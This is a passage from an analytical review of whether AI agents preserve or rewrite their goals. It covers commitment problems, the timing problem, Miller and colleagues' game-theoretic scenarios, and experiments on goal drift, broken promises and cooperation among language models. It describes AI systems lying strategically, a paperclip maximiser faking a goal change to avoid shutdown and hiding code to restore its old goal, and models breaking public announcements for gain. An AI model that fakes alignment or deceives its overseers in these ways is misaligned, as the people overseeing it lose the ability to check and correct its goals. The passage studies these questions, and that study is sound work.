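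For commitment problems, the proof's most important limit is its assumption that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable for a machine whose workings nobody else can see, but it fails in the desert, where the driver decides whether to stop by reading the hitchhiker's face. A realistic hitchhiker with no other remedy will therefore acquire a dislike of cheating. Foresight and the habit of judging by its present goal protect an agent from harmful changes, and they also lead it to make useful ones. MacIntosh's agent is realistic in this sense.

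### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider one that sometimes takes an action that is worse by up to ε. If this agent can modify itself, the value it stands to lose by step *t* can be as high as

min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

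The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 that is 22 steps ahead counts for only about 0.1 today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 may therefore accept a modification that will make it lose 1 by then. It may also accept one that will make it lose 10 by 44 steps ahead, which is everything it could have gained from that point on. This deterioration can be faster if the agent discounts the future more heavily.

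An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information is safer. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.1 at each step and its discount factor is 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2, however long it runs. The ability to modify itself does not raise this limit, because it never makes a change that looks harmful according to its almost correct utility function.

These are worst cases, and a careless agent may never make the mistakes that lead to them. Still, they give an agent some reason to prefer adopting a plan to adopting a new goal when either would get it a lift. An agent that adopts a bad plan can still use its original goal to recognise that the plan is bad, but an agent that botches a change of goal will judge any proposed repair by the botched goal.

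### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument is supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal, however pointless, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that dropping a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

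Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but does not press the button. On the first day, she has the goal and works towards it by painting all day. On the second day, she does not paint, but she no longer wants the wall to be blue. So it is hard to find a day on which she neglects a goal she has.

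Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality does not forbid abandoning a goal. They do not claim that Marian does better by losing hers, or predict that AI systems will abandon theirs.

The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it will not be unless she presses. We would call her irrational if she had declined to buy a second tin of paint knowing the shop would be shut the next day, and not pressing the button seems no different.

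Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to leave oneself without the means one will need, but they make an exception where the missing means is the goal itself. Without paint, Marian would fail on the second day to do something she still wanted to do, whereas if she lost the goal, she would fail only after she had stopped wanting to do it.

This answer puts too much weight on when the failure happens. Whether an agent is rational depends on how it chooses, given what it wants and believes at the time. Marian would fail without being irrational if she pressed the button and a storm then washed off the paint. If she bought no paint but a neighbour finished the wall for her, she would succeed despite being irrational.

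MacIntosh's life insurance example shows the same difficulty. A man wants his family to be secure after his death but turns down free insurance. By the time his family is poor, he is dead and no longer wants anything, so he never fails while he has the goal. Yet he clearly neglected the means to what he wanted. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception does not cover him because insurance is not a goal, but their reason for the exception applies to him as much as to Marian.

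Their argument is stronger for goals that an agent wants to achieve only while it has them. Someone who plans on Monday to eat cake the next day may want to eat it only if she still feels like it. If she loses the desire overnight and turns down a slice, she hasn't acted against what she wanted on Monday. Marian's goal could be like this, but the deterrence agent wants less harm in the world whether or not it goes on caring about harm.

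Critics of the timing problem might also borrow an idea from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, which Andreou (2023) discusses. Tenenbaum thinks that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a would-be author might lose nothing by putting off a book for one more day, yet never write it. But the author wants to write the book the whole time, whereas Marian wants a blue wall on only one of the two days. It is unclear which day's goal to judge the whole period by, so the delay objection is the better reply.

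Marian has one more defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* entry distinguishes what people have reason to do from what it would be coherent for them to do. Perhaps coherence requires only that Marian not want the wall to be blue while refusing to do what that takes. She could then meet this requirement either by pressing the button or by immediately giving up her goal.

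This may well show that simply dropping a goal is not incoherent. But it gives Marian no reason to drop hers, and if she decides by asking what will get the wall painted, she will press the button. A machine that picks whichever action scores highest over the whole future by its present utility function will do the same. Omohundro's argument needs only agents that choose this way, whether or not we would call agents that choose differently irrational.

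### Whether rationality can still require a change

The timing problem does not refute MacIntosh's claim that rationality can require an agent to change its goals. Suppose the deterrence agent could protect itself only by coming to want retaliation, but it keeps its old goal and the rival attacks. When the harm comes, the agent still wants as little harm as possible, so it has failed to take a necessary means to a goal it has at the time of failing. That is irrational even by the standard Southan and colleagues use to excuse Marian.

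If their argument worked, though, it would weaken MacIntosh's position in other ways. The deterrence agent could avoid the charge of irrationality by ceasing to care about harm, and the hitchhiker could do so by ceasing to want to go home. Rationality would then require the useful change only of agents that would otherwise keep their old goals.

If the timing argument is right, MacIntosh also loses his reason for keeping the change small. He wants it small because a broader change would do more damage by the standard of the old goal, but on the timing argument, damage to a goal the agent has given up doesn't count against the change. An agent that came to love war in general would then be no less rational than one that made a single exception for retaliation. The life insurance case suggests that such damage does count, at least when the goal concerns what happens in the world.

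### How likely an agent is to keep its goals

Bostrom also predicted that intelligent agents with all sorts of goals will probably try to preserve them. Gallow tests this by assuming that we know nothing about what an agent wants, and by treating the desirability of each outcome as random, independent of the others, and equal on average. In one simple decision, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will choose *a*.

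If the agent cares only about *a* and *b*, there is a 50 per cent chance that it prefers *b* and so keeps its desires. If it prefers *a*, it is indifferent between keeping and changing them. But it might also care about whether its desires change. A sophisticated agent foresees that if it keeps its desires, it will choose the better of *a* and *b*, so it changes them only if getting *a* after the change is better than both. Gallow concludes that it is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the values of the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, the chance is two-thirds, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and two of them involve keeping its desires.

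This bias exists because an agent that keeps its desires has more to choose from later. It disappears if keeping them leads to only one result. Suppose the driver will pick up only a hitchhiker that has come to hate cheating. The agent can then stay in the desert with its old desires or go home with new ones. Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is equally likely to favour either of two such acts. The hitchhiker in the original case favours going home only because we stipulated that it wants to.

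Gallow derives the bias towards keeping desires only for a sophisticated agent. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, and if its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. We can extend the example to a resolute agent, but the result depends on whether the agent would keep to its plan if its desires changed.

| Agent | What it can plan and carry out | Chance of keeping its desires |
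|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Keep its desires and take the better of *a* and *b*, or change them and take *a* | 2/3 |
| Resolute, but drops its plan if its desires change | Keep and take *a*, keep and take *b*, or change and take *a* | 2/3 |
| Resolute, and follows its plan whatever it comes to want | Any of these, or change and take *b* | 1/2 |

The last agent has no bias because its later desires do not determine what it does.

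Gallow does not claim that agents are biased towards keeping their desires in every decision, and he assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. People train AI systems for particular tasks, which probably makes some desires more likely than others. But the comparison does not depend much on where the desires come from. An agent that always acts on its latest desires has the most reason to protect them, because losing them would change everything it does afterwards. It is also the most likely to need new desires in a commitment problem.

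## AI objectives under pressure from other agents

Omohundro thought that AI systems would protect their goals, but he made an exception for a system that needs to deter attackers. Such a system could add a term to its utility function that values retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating sets back its other goals, and then show the new function to its rivals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. The idea is the same as MacIntosh's remedy for the deterrence case, which an AI system could carry out by editing its own code.

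Omohundro also mentions a system whose goal concerns the contents of its own utility function, and a system that deletes parts of its utility function to save memory. He regards all these exceptions as odd, but Miller and colleagues disagree about the one involving deterrence. They expect that an AI system too weak to ignore other agents will probably rewrite its goals to promise, threaten and bargain more effectively.

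### When a system would rewrite its goals

Miller and colleagues think three conditions hold in most cases where a system would want to change its utility function: it expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe its utility function at least in part. The other agents might read its code, or run a trusted program that examines the code and reports only the utility function. A system's actions also tend to reveal what it wants.

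The risk of losing future partners can discourage a system from cheating without any change to its goals, but this deterrent is weaker if the system can rewrite them. After cheating, it can win back trust by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to cheating. Its partners know this, so they rely less on its concern for its reputation. They may also start to distrust any system that could make itself honest and has not done so.

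A system does not always gain by making itself honest. Suppose that a castle is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that only the AI system defending it knows which. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one and, if unsure, only raids the fields. These outcomes are worth 100, 0 and 80 to the system. If everyone knows that the system cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. The system's expected score is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If everyone knows that the system can lie, the attacker ignores its announcements and always raids the fields, so the system scores 80.

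How much a system changes its goals depends on its environment. A system far more powerful than anyone else does not need to reassure or frighten anyone, so it will probably keep its original goal. A system that faces a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, and which ones will depend on how well it understands game theory. Miller and colleagues see this as a challenge to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They accept that each combination is possible in some environment, but not that each is possible in every environment.

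They expect the largest changes under extreme competition, where many systems need the same scarce resources to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and none coordinate. Suppose each system meets a random partner every day in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, and the only reliable way to agree to cooperate is to show that intention in its utility function. Let *p* be the share of a system's utility function devoted to influencing others, with the rest for things like paperclips. If a higher *p* brings more resources and many systems are barely surviving, competition will push *p* towards 1.

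Miller and colleagues compare this to a starving city in which Lord Voldemort offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone who wants to live will then mutilate themselves almost to death. Similarly, AI systems might give up nearly everything they originally wanted and all end up with almost the same utility function.

This convergence might not happen, because the systems might agree to limit *p*, or different goals might do best in different places. The best goal might also depend on others' goals. In the game of dividing 100 dollars, demanding 80 pays better than being flexible only while fewer than 60 per cent of opponents demand 80. A population would therefore tend to settle with 60 per cent demanding 80 and the rest flexible.

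### How a goal can turn into its opposite

A system that judges each change to its goals by its current goal can still end up working against its original one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a system that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. A third system, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

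Miller and colleagues give no figures, but these illustrate the reasoning:

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the original paperclip goal | Score by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Alliance, then war with the third system | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All three adopt the third system's goal | 0 | 150 | 0 | 75 |

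The paperclip maximiser forms the alliance because 60 is better than 40. When the third system arrives, it judges the threat by the shared goal and gives in because 75 is better than 30. It now wants to rid the world of paperclips, although each change looked good when it agreed to it.

To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the system should include in its first new goal an enormous penalty for any later change that would be worse by the original goal. If it includes such a penalty every time it changes goals, it will adopt a new goal only if that goal does better by the standard of all its earlier ones. In the example, it would refuse the third system's terms, because accepting them would mean no paperclips instead of 30.

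But the safeguard may not save the alliance. Even with the same safeguard, the former thumbtack maximiser could accept the terms, because they would bring 150 thumbtacks instead of 30. The paperclip maximiser would then have two enemies. To avoid this, each ally would have to protect the other's original goal as well as its own.

### If the system can choose a policy instead

Miller and colleagues recognise that decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but they decline to go down "that rabbit hole". Decision theory matters for most of their cases, because keeping a promise, threatening revenge, demanding 80 dollars and refusing blackmail all influence others through what the system would do. A system that can choose policies could get the same results without changing its goal, as long as others could read its policy as well as they could have read a new goal.

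In the castle case, a policy can do better than either honesty or a known readiness to lie. A reader commenting on Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, suggested that the system could use a publicly visible random device to decide whether to stay silent about a strong castle. Suppose the system never lies, announces a strong castle half the times it has one, and otherwise says nothing. When it is silent, the castle has a one-in-three chance of being strong. If that is enough doubt to make the attacker settle for a raid, the system gets 100 a quarter of the time and 80 otherwise, for an average of 85. The policy sometimes requires silence when speaking would save the system's fields, but an updateless system can follow it without changing its goals.

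A paperclip maximiser could also form the alliance by following a policy of making both products equally for as long as its ally did. It would still have its original goal when it met the third system, so it would need no special safeguard to make it refuse to abolish paperclips. Its ally might still desert it, unless the ally's policy ruled that out.

Some reasons to change goals remain. An enemy that wants to frustrate whatever the system currently values will make green paperclips only if the system really hates them. A partner may also find goals easier to read than policies. The extreme competition example similarly assumes that systems can reliably agree to cooperate only through their utility functions.

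Even if policies were just as visible, extreme competition might prevent a system from acting on its old goal. If any system that spends resources on paperclips dies, a paperclip maximiser must stop making them to survive. From outside, it might seem to have the same goal as its rivals. But if the competition eased, it would go back to making paperclips, while a system that had rewritten its goal would make few or none.

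### What this means for designers

If AI systems rewrite their goals to deal with other agents, designers cannot count on a system to keep the goal they gave it. Its goal will come to depend on which agents it meets and what they can see. A system powerful enough to ignore everyone else is the most likely to keep its goal, but if its designers got that goal wrong, they would have little chance of correcting it.

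The same process might improve a bad goal. Miller and colleagues describe a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that believes its programmers may turn it off, so it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function. Later, it divides the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers and the rest of humanity. Its goals therefore no longer favour turning everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to do so.

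But the system would have served its original goal best by faking the change and turning on people later. The happy ending therefore depends on whether people can check its goals while it is still weak. Even a real change might not last, because the system could hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old goal. The changed system in the story spends considerable resources searching itself for such a virus. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Häggström, nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AI.

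A system that chooses policies could keep its goal and still act in ways its designers did not foresee. For example, they might give it the goal of minimising harm and later discover that it will retaliate after an attack. Nobody has to program this commitment, and the system need not have thought of it before the attack. To find such commitments, designers would have to question the system about many situations, including ones where carrying out the commitment would by then look pointless.

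If the system follows Meacham's rule, it keeps to the strategy that its first goal favoured, so correcting its goal later might not remove its commitments either. Fixed goals are also desirable only if the goals are good. A paperclip maximiser with a reliable policy might keep every bargain it made with people and still care only about paperclips.

Designers could instead build a system that cannot change its goals and chooses afresh at each step. Its behavior would be easier to predict from its goals, but others could not trust its promises without enforceable contracts or some other external commitment device.

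### Holding to an assigned goal

Experiments with language models have so far tested simpler abilities. Researchers give the models their goals as written instructions, and the models cannot modify their own workings. A change in a model's behaviour does not by itself show whether its goal or its policy has changed, since it may also have misunderstood its instructions.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in a simulated stock-trading task and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted from its goal to some extent. They drifted much less when told to pursue only that goal.

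In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, all released by 2025. They told each model to maximise profit, then sent it messages from stakeholders worried about the environment. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1, and a fund with three-quarters of its money in profitable stocks and a quarter in green ones scores 0.25. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the others stayed at or near 0.

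The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Another model replaced it ten steps after the switch was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten more steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks they had inherited, which suggests that they knew the goal but did not fully act on it.

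In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then instructed it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Qwen had also continued GPT-4o-mini's drift, so a simpler explanation than goal preservation is that it tends to continue whatever it finds in the record of earlier steps.

The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest patients first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in this setting returned to the assigned goal.

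None of these tests gave a model a strategic reason to change its goal. No rival offered a fund better terms for caring about emissions, so drifting only reduced the fund's profit. The tests show that a model can stick to its instructions under persuasion, but they don't show what it would do if visibly changing its goal would help it achieve the old one.

### Keeping one's word

Experiments on promises come closer to a commitment problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with three to five players. They told each model which moves it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They took opportunities to gain without harming the group 72.9 per cent of the time on average, and opportunities to gain only at the group's expense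 38.4 per cent of the time.

These results provide little evidence about whether the models can be resolute. The researchers chose the announcements, did not enforce them, and instructed each model to maximise its payout. A resolute agent would have had no plan of its own to keep, and an updateless agent could often break its word too, because the other players' moves did not depend on its policy. When a model broke its word, its written reasoning usually showed little awareness of doing so.

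In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In one of the six games, diners split a bill. If all five order the cheap dish, each scores 3, and if all order the expensive one, each scores 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

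How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of one model, the lowest and highest rates were:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when rewards depend on the least effort anyone makes | 61.9%, when one player must volunteer or all lose |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when rewards depend on the least effort anyone makes | 96.7%, when diners split a bill |
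| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players share a fishing lake | 98.6%, when a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go |

Where the rates were highest, the deception was usually already in the private plan. But breaking an announcement was not always selfish. In the diners' game, Llama often announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group almost as well off as it could be.

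Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the diners' game but only 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. The payoffs had not changed, so it may have learned that honesty served the same goal better. Groups of different models adjusted less well. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them, and the resulting gaps in payoff lasted all ten rounds.

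In both experiments, players announced only their own next move and never threatened to punish anyone for a particular choice. The experiment on surrogate goals tested whether models give in to threats, but not whether they would carry out their own threats.

### Reading each other's programs

A model can make its policy visible by writing a program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84.2 per cent of the time even after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

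They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, and let each copy rewrite its program nine times, each time after seeing its opponent's previous one. Some copies were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only 9.9 per cent of the rewritten programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The copies therefore changed their policies in response to each other while their assigned goals stayed fixed.

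Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate evolution among the three types. In a game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest types was stable, and so was a population of deceptive types. So competition among these agents did not always favour the same goal, a possibility Miller and colleagues had allowed for.

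Programs can offer stronger guarantees than a model can get by reading them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs which cooperate once they can prove the other will cooperate are also provably safe from exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues have produced a computer-checked version of the theory behind such programs. It is about 159,000 lines long, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. An AI system that others cannot analyse might still earn their trust, without changing its goals, by handing a decision to a short program that they can check.

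### Copies and Newcomb's problem

AI systems may also meet copies of themselves, or systems that reason similarly. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence of what such a system will do, whereas one that follows causal decision theory judges each option only by what choosing it would cause.

In McClennen's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 1. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 4*s* + (1 − *s*) and defecting is worth 2, so an evidential agent should cooperate if *s* is above one-third. If the other player instead does the opposite of the agent when it doesn't match, defecting is worth 2*s* + 5(1 − *s*), and *s* must be above two-thirds. A causal agent defects in both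 cases, whatever *s* is.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for their similarity to their opponent in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at a score of 0 per cent, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, its highest rate, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

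The models did not always use the score sensibly. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise.

Tests of reasoning about such problems show what models understand more clearly than how they would act. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of 407 questions correctly on a test about accurate predictors and near-copies. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40 per cent. Another 130 questions on the test concern attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no objectively correct answers.

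Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. The blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that every model chose one box in an informal test in June 2025, and reaches the same conclusion about models current in early 2026. But a model that recommends taking one box may not act on the same reasoning when it has something to lose, and may not pay a driver who has already brought it home.

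A model that cooperates with its near-copy might have come to care about the copy, or it might only expect the copy to match its choice. The models' written reasoning favours the second explanation, because it regularly mentioned the model's own payoff and seldom the total for both players, though written reasoning can leave out what led to a choice. Researchers could test this by giving a cooperating model an unexpected chance to take some of the other player's winnings when the other player could not do the same. A model that cares only about its own payoff should take the money, while one that cares enough about the other player should leave it.
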